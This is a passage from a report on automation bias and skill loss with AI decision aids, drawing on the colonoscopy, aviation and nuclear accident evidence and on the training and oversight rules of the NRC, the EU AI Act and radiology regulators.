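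The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

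This is the most direct evidence that regular use of an AI aid can reduce what specialists find without it. It does not prove deskilling, because something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, nearly doubled from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might have found fewer growths whether or not they had used the software.

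Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, which is less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally show that such software increases detection, so something besides a loss of unaided skill may have lowered the rate in the second period, such as workload or a different mix of patients. The numbers are too small to be sure, and 25.3% could differ from both 28.4% and 22.4% by chance.

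Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to forget how to search. A change of habit seems at least as likely. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each growth may move their eyes less or wait for a prompt even when the aid is off. This matters for training because a reminder that the aid is off might be enough to correct a habit, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

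A stronger study would compare centres that introduced the AI with centres that did not, over the same months. If unaided detection fell only where doctors had used AI, workload and season would be unlikely to explain the drop. The study would also need to run longer to show whether the drop grows, levels off or disappears.

### Which flying skills fade first

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades, so they provide longer-term evidence on the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some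 lost track of their position without a map display, and others were unsure which navigation step came next or failed to recognise an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann found more reason for concern about hand-flying skills in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies are compatible if control skills become less precise without disappearing. Both compared different pilots at one time, so neither tracked decline in the same people. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly.

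The order in which skills fade matters in control rooms. Opening a valve from a panel is not difficult to remember. Keeping a mental picture of the plant, noticing that a level sensor has failed and deciding what to do next are closer to the skills that Casner's pilots had trouble with. A diagnosis aid would take over these skills, so a refresher course that only had operators work the controls by hand would probably train the wrong ones.

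### What people say about trusting an aid

Surveys are the easiest way to learn about an aid's users, and they reveal concerns that performance data miss. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at images of ships on a collision course, said what they would do, and then saw the same situation with advice from a "maritime assistant". Most disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. Their trust was almost the same in simple and crowded traffic, and did not differ significantly with age or experience.

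In their written answers, respondents worried that faulty sensors or jammed satellite signals would produce wrong advice, and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves. The studies of experienced doctors and pilots cannot address the second worry, because the people in them had already acquired their skills.

Most participants also said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. They had no reason to change, because the assistant's advice was always correct and they mostly had the right answer already, so this is not evidence of independent judgement. The survey does not show what they would do at night with a wrong recommendation on the screen. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it.

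Surveys of radiologists have often asked about jobs and attitudes instead of reliance on AI. In 2021, Huisman and colleagues published answers from 1,041 radiologists and residents in 54 countries, mostly in Europe. Of these, 38% feared that AI would replace them, and 48% had an open and proactive attitude to it. People who knew more about AI tended to be less afraid. A hospital could use such results to plan how to introduce an aid, but a radiologist's attitude to AI may not predict whether they follow its marks or check each one.

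What people say about an automated aid can differ from how they use it. According to Stein, airline pilots in one experiment said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so when the alert appeared in the simulator. The Berlin students regained their trust in the aid after a failure but went on checking it carefully. Questionnaire answers alone would have suggested that the pilots were safe and that the students had become less cautious.

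## Accidents and what they changed in training and design

Researchers rarely observe an automatic system misleading people in field studies, but investigators of a serious accident can often reconstruct such a moment from recorders, printouts and interviews. Three such investigations changed how nuclear operators and airline pilots train and what equipment they use. In each accident, a trained crew got a wrong or confusing picture of what was happening from its instruments, though none of the accidents involved machine learning.

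### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept its cooling water liquid by holding it under high pressure. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, controlled that pressure, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too high. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

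A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators believed the light and did not heed other signs of a leak. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open valve did not state that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

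No instrument showed how much water was left in the cooling system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) lists this among the major design failures. Operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, which is normally a good guide. But as pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The control room displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing indicated directly that the two readings together meant the water was boiling.

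This misleading level was dangerous because operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid". A full pressurizer has no steam left to cushion changes in pressure. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

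More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. The Kemeny Commission recorded a shift supervisor's testimony that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm gave operators little information even on a normal day.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. They were luckier, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, which describes the start of the two events as almost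 identical. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, ignored warnings and a badly designed control room. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, the commission called for accredited training institutions and for the industry to set its own standards of excellence.

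The NRC asked the Human Factors Society to investigate design shortcomings at US reactors. The society, now HFES, credits that work with significant improvements in control rooms, though it is judging its own profession. Reforms in this period also introduced the shift technical advisor and symptom-oriented procedures. These procedures let a crew protect the core without first working out which valve has failed. Simulators became a routine part of training.

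### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and its speed readings no longer agreed. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had never trained to do.

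One of the pilots of Air France Flight 447 raised the nose. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) reports that the plane climbed to 38,000 feet and then fell at 10,000 feet a minute. At that rate, the whole descent would take less than four minutes. The plane had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) to produce enough lift. The cockpit did not display this angle. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* the pilots never referred to it. All 228 people on board died.

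Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this autopilot did. The pilots could see that it had disconnected, but they did not know why. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes a BEA finding that a series of failure messages did not help the pilots identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure. A control-room aid that shuts down should therefore show the crew which input it has lost and which readings they can still use.

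Three of the BEA's ten recommendations in July 2011 concerned training in manual flying. Its final report a year later added more than two dozen. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) describes the report's call for training that helps crews recognise and cope with surprises. The BEA also asked Europe's aviation regulator to study a dedicated warning that would make such a situation easier to understand.

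Airlines have since put more emphasis on manual flying and on upset training, in which pilots practise recognising and recovering from stalls and extreme attitudes. These are different skills, so more practice in holding a steady altitude might have prevented the first sharp pull on the controls but would not necessarily have helped the pilots recognise the stall. Casner's simulator study of airline pilots found the same divide between handling and thinking. In a draft of its *Flight Standardization Board Report*, the 2026 training guidance for the Boeing 737, the US Federal Aviation Administration accordingly asks airlines to cover thinking and communication as well as control skills in their manual-flying exercises.

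### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they would have made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could counter it with their trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

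Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Pilots did train for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the stabilizer moves without a command. The procedure was to switch off its electric motor and trim by hand.

The NTSB compared three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The first two were on the same aircraft.

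| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Switched off the electric trim and continued by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down commands with the trim switches, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently switched off the electric trim, then restored it | Crashed, 157 deaths |

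On all three flights, the faulty reading also triggered the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and it made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and correct it. In its simulator tests, it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure, so its test pilots did not face the alerts that accompanied the movement on the real flights. The crews' responses differed on the three flights, and none matched Boeing's assumptions.

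Researchers could easily make the same mistake when testing an AI aid if they simulate its bad advice but not the fault behind it. Suppose they type a wrong diagnosis onto the aid's screen while every gauge in the simulator works normally. Operators can then check the diagnosis against good readings. If a broken level sensor had caused the wrong diagnosis, it might also have set off alarms and corrupted the gauge they would use to check.

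After the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabilizer procedure that described the symptoms, but it was not enough to prevent the second. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was already holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Based on the recorder data, they later seem to have restored the electric trim, and MCAS activated once more.

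In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone. The redesign also activated the sensor disagreement alert on every MAX, where previously it had worked only on planes with an optional gauge.

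Families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight objected to the design and to MCAS being unavailable after a failure. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that the plane can continue and land safely without MCAS. By the same reasoning, an advisory aid can withdraw its diagnosis and display the reason when its inputs conflict, provided the crew has stayed practiced enough to manage without it.

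Regulators also changed their minds about training. An early FAA draft called for ground instruction on MCAS but no simulator session, as AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported. After trials in September 2020 with airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union, the regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed simulator training too. The required exercises are:

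- an MCAS activation during a stall or near-stall, followed by recovery
- a runaway stabilizer that the pilot must correct by hand
- manual trimming during an approach and a go-around
- an activation of the new monitor that stops faulty stabilizer commands
- a false high angle-of-attack reading during take-off that makes airspeed unreliable

Ground training must also cover single faults that set off several alerts, and crews must practise deciding which alert to deal with first. The 2026 draft still requires this in recurrent training. The FAA extended some of the new training to pilots of the previous 737 generation, which has similar warning and trim systems.

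### How far the lessons hold

An accident report can show that a sequence of failures is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens. The Kemeny Commission noted that American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979. One accident in 400 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about one per 70 reactor-years and one per 16,000. The commission had better evidence on frequency from a 1974 risk study, which had found small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on.

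The three MAX flights disprove the assumption that crews would reliably respond correctly, but they don't show what proportion would. Investigators choose flights because something went wrong, and a crew that dealt with the fault at once might never have attracted an investigation. The three flights are therefore not a random sample. If 90% of crews responded as Boeing assumed, the chance that three randomly chosen crews would all do otherwise would be one in 1,000, but that calculation doesn't apply to flights selected this way.

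Accidents are poor evidence of automation's overall value because nobody investigates the flights it saved. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended better diagnostic tools rather than fewer aids, so that crews could see which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. The BEA's director called the Air France situation "salvageable" in The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds*. That may be true, but the pilots did not know they were in a stall. The Davis-Besse crew made a mistake similar to the Three Mile Island crew's before anyone knew where it could lead, so the Three Mile Island crew was probably not unusually careless. The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could control the fault, though not that most crews would.

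Each accident also has more causes than a single lesson can cover. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesia's final report on the crash listed nine contributing factors. These could support a lesson about maintenance as easily as one about pilots, because a repair shop had miscalibrated the faulty sensor and nobody detected the error before the flight.

Experiments support some of the lessons better than others. The relief-valve light closely resembles the false green tick in the Halden procedure tests, where a crew trained to check every step was not misled. The move from written warnings to simulator practice fits the Berlin experiments, in which experiencing an aid's failures protected students better than hearing about them. The regulators' trials established that the MAX training was acceptable, but did not establish how much it improved pilots' responses.

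The lesson about competing alerts has moderate support. The NTSB cites research in which such alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses, and participants in the simulated chemical plant had similar trouble. It is less certain how much a diagnostic tool would help, particularly if it sometimes ranks the wrong alarm first. The case for comparing two sensors or limiting how far MCAS can move the stabilizer relies less on psychological research, because engineers can test those protections directly.

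Machine learning makes the engineering lessons harder to apply. Engineers could trace how a bad sensor affected MCAS and write a rule to prevent those effects. They cannot list every way a language model might misread a plant, so a check for disagreeing sensors would catch only some of its errors. Limiting the aid to advice would keep it from moving a valve, but operators could still make a harmful change themselves, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut the cooling water. Those operators also needed a direct measurement of the remaining water, and operators with an AI aid would still need a measurement that does not pass through the aid.

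## What nuclear, medical and AI rules require

Most American rules on operator training and control room design date from the years after Three Mile Island. They do not mention AI, but they apply to an AI aid that changes a licensed operator's job or the equipment in the control room. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* states that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. The agency's NUREG reports are guidance, so a plant may use another method if it can show that the method meets the regulation.

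### Training and licensing operators

Section 50.120 of the federal nuclear regulations requires every power plant to use a systematic approach to training. The rule covers nine kinds of staff, including shift supervisors, shift technical advisors, maintenance technicians and non-licensed operators. Part 55, which governs licensed operators, defines this approach as having five steps.

1. The plant analyses the job to establish what people have to do.
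2. Trainers turn the analysis into learning objectives, which describe what a person should be able to do after training.
3. They design and teach a course that meets the objectives.
4. They test whether each trainee has mastered the objectives.
5. They check how trained people perform at work and revise the course.

Each plant chooses its own training content, so no rule specifically requires a lesson on AI aids. But an aid changes the job, and section 50.120 requires plants to revise their training when equipment or procedures change. The fifth step will work poorly for an AI aid because operators may work for years without encountering one of its errors. The plant would have to get most of this feedback from a simulator.

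Applicants for an operator's licence must pass a written examination and an operating test. The licence lasts six years, during which operators follow a requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licence active.

That minimum comes to about 240 hours a year. If the operator in the earlier example used the aid 200 times in 2,000 hours of work, a colleague working only the minimum would use it about 24 times a year. Because the aid errs once in 500 uses, that colleague would meet an error roughly once in 20 years. The rule therefore keeps operators familiar with the plant but not with the aid's mistakes.

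Part 55 (eCFR) defines a reactor's controls as mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects its reactivity or power level. An aid that only displays advice is therefore not a control, and using it does not by itself require a licence. The rules reserve the manipulation of controls for licensed operators and supervised trainees, so software may not move a control rod unless the NRC has approved the software as part of the plant's automatic control system.

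The simulator rules probably apply to an advisory aid too. Part 55 defines a plant-referenced simulator as one that models the systems operators use in the control room and lets them follow the real plant's procedures. If the simulator lacked the AI aid, crews would train and take their licence tests without a tool they use at work. Keeping the simulator matched to the control room could be difficult if the vendor updates the aid often. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* describes a draft NRC guide from 2026 that endorses the 2018 edition of the industry's simulator standard. Under the draft, a simulator needs enough scope and fidelity for operating tests, requalification and the practice at the controls required for a licence.

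Part 55 may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision of it under the title "Regulatory enhancements for reactor licensing, decommissioning, and operational oversight". PolicyRisk's *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) reports that a proposed rule with almost the same title is open for comment until 9 November 2026. This seems to be the overhaul described in gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), which would cover both existing and new plants and aims to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk analysis. The present requirements stand until the NRC issues a final rule.

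### The twelve elements of NUREG-0711

The NRC uses NUREG-0711 to review whether a designer has properly accounted for the people who will run a plant. Its third revision, from 2012, has twelve elements, covering work from planning through the years after start-up. The table lists them in order.

| Element | What it normally covers | What an AI aid changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme management | Who does the human factors work, and when | Someone has to remain responsible for the aid after each software update |
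| 2. Operating experience review | Lessons from similar plants and equipment | There is little control room experience with AI, so designers need evidence from other fields |
| 3. Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | What the plant must do, and whether people or machines do it | Designers must state which parts of detection, diagnosis and planning the crew still does itself |
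| 4. Task analysis | The information, time and skill each task needs | Checking the aid becomes a task, with its own time and its own instruments |
| 5. Staffing and qualifications | How many people are needed, and with what knowledge | The crew must be large enough to run the plant when the aid is off or wrong |
| 6. Treatment of important human actions | Actions that matter most to safety | Analysts must ask whether wrong advice could make the crew omit or undo such an action |
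| 7. Human-system interface design | Displays, alarms and controls | The crew needs plant readings that do not pass through the aid |
| 8. Procedure development | Written instructions for normal and emergency work | Procedures must settle what the crew does when the aid contradicts them |
| 9. Training programme development | Courses based on the tasks | Trainees need practice with an aid that is wrong and with no aid at all |
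| 10. Verification and validation | Checks on the finished design | Test crews must face wrong advice as well as plant faults |
| 11. Design implementation | Whether the installed equipment matches the tested design | The plant must confirm the model version, settings and data connections |
| 12. Human performance monitoring | Whether performance holds up in service | The plant must keep measuring how many of the aid's errors crews catch |

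The last column is an interpretation, because NUREG-0711 has no separate criteria for AI aids. It shows that almost every problem in the research fits naturally into the existing process. However, the process does not specify how many of the aid's errors a crew must catch, and it assumes that engineers finish the design, whereas a vendor may replace the model behind an AI aid several times a year.

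Existing plants also need a way to add automation to control rooms designed decades ago. Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2021), in *Development of an Assessment Methodology*, set out such a method for Idaho National Laboratory. A plant starts by describing how it wants people and automation to work together, then analyses functions and tasks, designs the system and validates it. The researchers identify insufficient guidance, perceived licensing risk and doubts about the financial return as barriers to digital upgrades. Guidance that does not cover AI could therefore delay a useful aid as well as allow a poor one into use.

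### Testing the crew and the equipment together

The most important test in NUREG-0711 is integrated system validation, in which trained crews run realistic scenarios on the finished design. It comes late in the process because it checks whether displays, procedures, staffing and training work together, even if each has already passed its own review.

The test team first chooses a sample of conditions, including normal operation, equipment failures, accidents and situations known to be hard for people. The crews should resemble those who will run the plant and should not include the designers. They work in a high-fidelity simulator while the team records what happens to the plant, whether operators complete their tasks, and how workload and situation awareness change. The team sets acceptance criteria in advance. If a crew does not meet one, the team has to find out why, and the designers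 have to correct or justify the problem before claiming that the design is valid.

Morrow and Hughes Green stress broad sampling and close observation of the operators. Broad sampling is essential for an AI aid, because a validation in which the aid was always right could not measure h0, the crew's accuracy when the aid is wrong. NUREG-0711 already calls for validation to include instrument and interface failures, but a team could satisfy this by blanking a screen, without ever testing how a crew responds to a confident but wrong diagnosis from the aid.

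An average success rate can also hide the failure. Suppose each crew runs 20 scenarios, the aid gives wrong advice in only one, and half the crews follow it. If the crews succeed in all the other scenarios, the overall success rate is 97.5%. The team would have to report the wrong-advice scenario separately, with its own success criterion. Even then, the number of crews would be small, so validation is better for finding serious design faults than for proving that operators rarely make a mistake.

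A plant that adds an advisory aid to an existing control room may not need an NRC review of such a test. Section 50.59 lets plants change their equipment without prior approval unless the change meets one of several conditions, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. A plant might reasonably conclude that software that only displays text meets none of them. If the change needs a licence amendment, NRC reviewers can use NUREG-0711 with NUREG-1764, a guide to reviewing changes in what operators have to do.

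### Displays and degraded instruments

NUREG-0711 covers the design process, and NUREG-0700 covers the resulting design. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the fourth revision of NUREG-0700 includes criteria for displays, alarms and how operators move between screens in digital control rooms. A reviewer might use these criteria to check whether the labels on an AI aid's screen are consistent or whether an alarm stands out, but they don't cover whether the aid's diagnosis is right.

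The NRC's research on degraded digital instruments comes closer to that problem. O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC studied how partial failures of sensors, automation, communications or displays affect operators. They reviewed experiments, standards and plant events, and examined a digital feedwater control system, the same kind of equipment as in the imagined leak. Their report has guidelines for helping operators detect and manage a degraded system.

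An AI aid could likewise show which of its conclusions depend on a missing, old or doubtful input. This would not warn the crew when every sensor works but the model's conclusion is wrong.

Such guidance can also be slow to develop. Brookhaven produced an early version in 2010, the NRC added the guidelines to NUREG-0700 in July 2020, and the full report appeared in December 2025. Language models have changed far more in five years than digital feedwater controllers did in fifteen. Guidance that described particular models would soon be out of date, so lasting guidance would have to focus on what the crew must be able to see and do.

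### New reactors under Part 53

In March 2026 the NRC announced its final Part 53 rule, an optional route for licensing new reactors of any type. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that the rule has been described as the first new reactor licensing framework since 1989 and was due to take effect 30 days after publication in April.

Section 53.730(a), as Morrow and Hughes Green quote it, legally requires a plant's design to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people perform or support safety and emergency functions, whether in a control room, at a local panel or in a remote centre. The phrase isn't tied to a fixed list of methods, so reviewers could ask for newer evidence on AI aids without a new rule. But applicants can't know in advance what a reviewer will regard as state of the art.

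Other, more specific parts of section 53.730 require a concept of operations, an allocation of functions, a review of operating experience and a staffing plan. They also require displays of important safety readings, automatic notice when a safety system has been bypassed, and direct indication of whether equipment can perform its safety function. Operators need this evidence to reject a wrong diagnosis, but it helps only if it does not pass through the AI aid first.

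Part 53 distinguishes two kinds of plant by whether operators must help bring an accident under control. They must at an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, but not at a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Operators at the self-reliant kind may work under a general licence instead of individual NRC licences. The rule's headings, as shown on CustomsMobile, include training, examination and proficiency programmes for these operators.

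How closely the NRC looks at human factors also depends on the design. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains that NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors and may not suit small plants that need few human actions. Reviewers therefore build a plan for each application. An earlier draft, the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), describes the five steps, and the final version keeps them:

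1. *Characterisation* establishes how the plant and its people will work.
2. *Targeting* identifies the features that deserve a human factors review.
3. *Screening* selects which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine.
4. *Grading* chooses the standards that reviewers will apply.
5. *Assembly* turns these choices into a plan with methods, people and dates.

The final version added a requirement for the equipment that licensed operators need to start a shutdown. It also lets reviewers use the process for some reactor applications under the older rules.

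Scaling the review makes sense, because a plant that is safe without human help should not need the same scrutiny as one that depends on quick decisions. But reviewers using this method could overlook an AI aid if they look only for actions that operators must take. At Three Mile Island, operators caused harm by taking an action they should not have taken. Reviewers of a plant that is safe without human help should therefore check whether its automatic protection would still work if an operator followed bad advice and interfered with it.

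The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists vendor-provided training, new examination criteria, alternatives to minimum staffing, and remote and autonomous operation among the matters the agency still expects to consider. Vendor training deserves particular care if the same company sells the AI aid, because the vendor has a commercial reason to emphasize how well its software works, even though it also knows the most about how the software fails.

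### What nuclear regulators have issued on AI

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found that the present framework is generally sufficient for AI, but that some areas needed clearer guidance. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the assessment identified possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, such as actions that a guide assumes a person performs and test programmes that may leave out AI. Training and human factors engineering appear together under "miscellaneous".

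An NRC working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred several kinds of guidance, from a short desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. Its least preferred options included a new regulation and doing nothing. One reason to act, according to Dennis, is that without guidance neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily judge whether an application is complete.

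Agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* describe the agency's first detailed exercise, a tabletop project on using machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, with a draft report presented in March 2026. Condition monitoring is a sensible place to begin because plants already use it, but the project is unlikely to show how a control room crew would respond to wrong advice during an upset.

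The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, is mostly about how the agency itself will adopt and govern AI in its regulatory work. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, officials announced in September 2026 that a revised strategy was months away. The chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, also said the NRC was evaluating where its approach to licensees' use of AI might need to change. She wants the agency's employees to know how to validate an AI answer, how to challenge it and when human judgement must prevail. Those would be good learning objectives for operators too, though her remarks do not bind any plant.

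In early November 2026, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page still listed the 2025 plan as the latest. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, including the page's title. The new term refers to the same technologies, so it does not change a plant's duties.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles for using AI safely and securely, including attention to human and organisational factors, but creates no new duties. The American regulator, the NRC, is now working with French and German bodies on a more practical framework for software that analyses text, such as reports of plant events. This framework concerns regulators'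 own oversight, and experts keep the final judgement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a broader guide to human factors in plant design, SSG-51, in 2019. Like NUREG-0711, it covers human factors work from planning and analysis through design and validation to monitoring in service. National regulators decide whether to make such guidance binding. SSG-51 predates control room language models, but its recommendations on automation, displays and validation apply to them as to other software. A company selling the same aid in several countries could use the guide as a common starting point, then add whatever each regulator requires.

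### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that covers AI in many industries. It places some duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and others on deployers, who use it in their work. A software company would usually be the provider, and a power plant or hospital would be the deployer.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required both providers and deployers to take measures to give staff enough knowledge of AI for the systems they use, allowing for their experience and the setting. This AI literacy duty applied from February 2025 and covered even low-risk systems, such as a plant's document search. It did not prescribe a course or an examination. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. An employer should therefore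 check the amended text of Article 4 before relying on older guidance.

The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

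These articles cover much of what meaningful human judgement requires, especially skill and authority, but they do not require a plant or hospital to show that its people reject wrong output. Awareness of automation bias is a low standard, given how little warnings helped in the Berlin experiments. A provider could meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and a deployer with a short lecture, unless regulators or technical standards require evidence of performance.

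Whether a control room aid is high-risk depends on its function. The Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, but doesn't mention nuclear plants separately. There is a strong case for including software that detects a dangerous loss of cooling. The case for a diagnosis aid is less certain, but its failure could endanger people if the crew relied on it. A tool that searches old maintenance reports would normally fall outside the category, though that could change if a plant connected it to live data for use during an event.

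The rules are clearer for radiology. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. European rules generally require this for software that informs a diagnosis. An aid that marks possible cancers would therefore be high-risk, as would most aids that draft findings from an image. Software that only turns a radiologist's speech into text probably would not be.

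Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, a European plant or hospital must still comply with nuclear safety law, device law and its duties as an employer.

### What radiology requires of users

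Medical regulators concentrate on the device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has a rule for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The manufacturer must supply test results showing that image readers perform better with the software when they use it as instructed. The labelling must describe the intended users and the training they need to read images with the software. This is more evidence about users than makers of many other products must provide, but readers at the hospitals that buy the software do not have to pass a test with it.

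American mammography rules show that regulators can require more of individuals. Doctors who interpret mammograms must have specialist training, read a minimum number of examinations and keep up their education. They also need at least eight hours of training in any new mammographic modality (a new way of producing the image) before working alone with it. AI software that only helps to interpret the image does not appear to count as a new modality, so the rules may not require formal training before a radiologist uses it.

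Professional bodies fill part of this gap with guidance. In 2024, radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on buying, introducing and monitoring AI tools. In 2025, four American societies published a teaching syllabus that separates what users, buyers, clinical collaborators and developers need to know. The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary recognition programme for departments that govern their AI, test it before use and monitor its results. None of these measures requires radiologists to practise on AI drafts that contain errors.

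The nuclear approach has the advantage of testing people on the system they will use. Licensed operators train in a simulator of their own control room, take regular operating tests there and respond to a simulated accident as a crew. A hospital usually relies on a study of readers at other hospitals, who may have had more time, different patients and special preparation. Its own readers could be more prone to automation bias than those in the study without anybody finding out.

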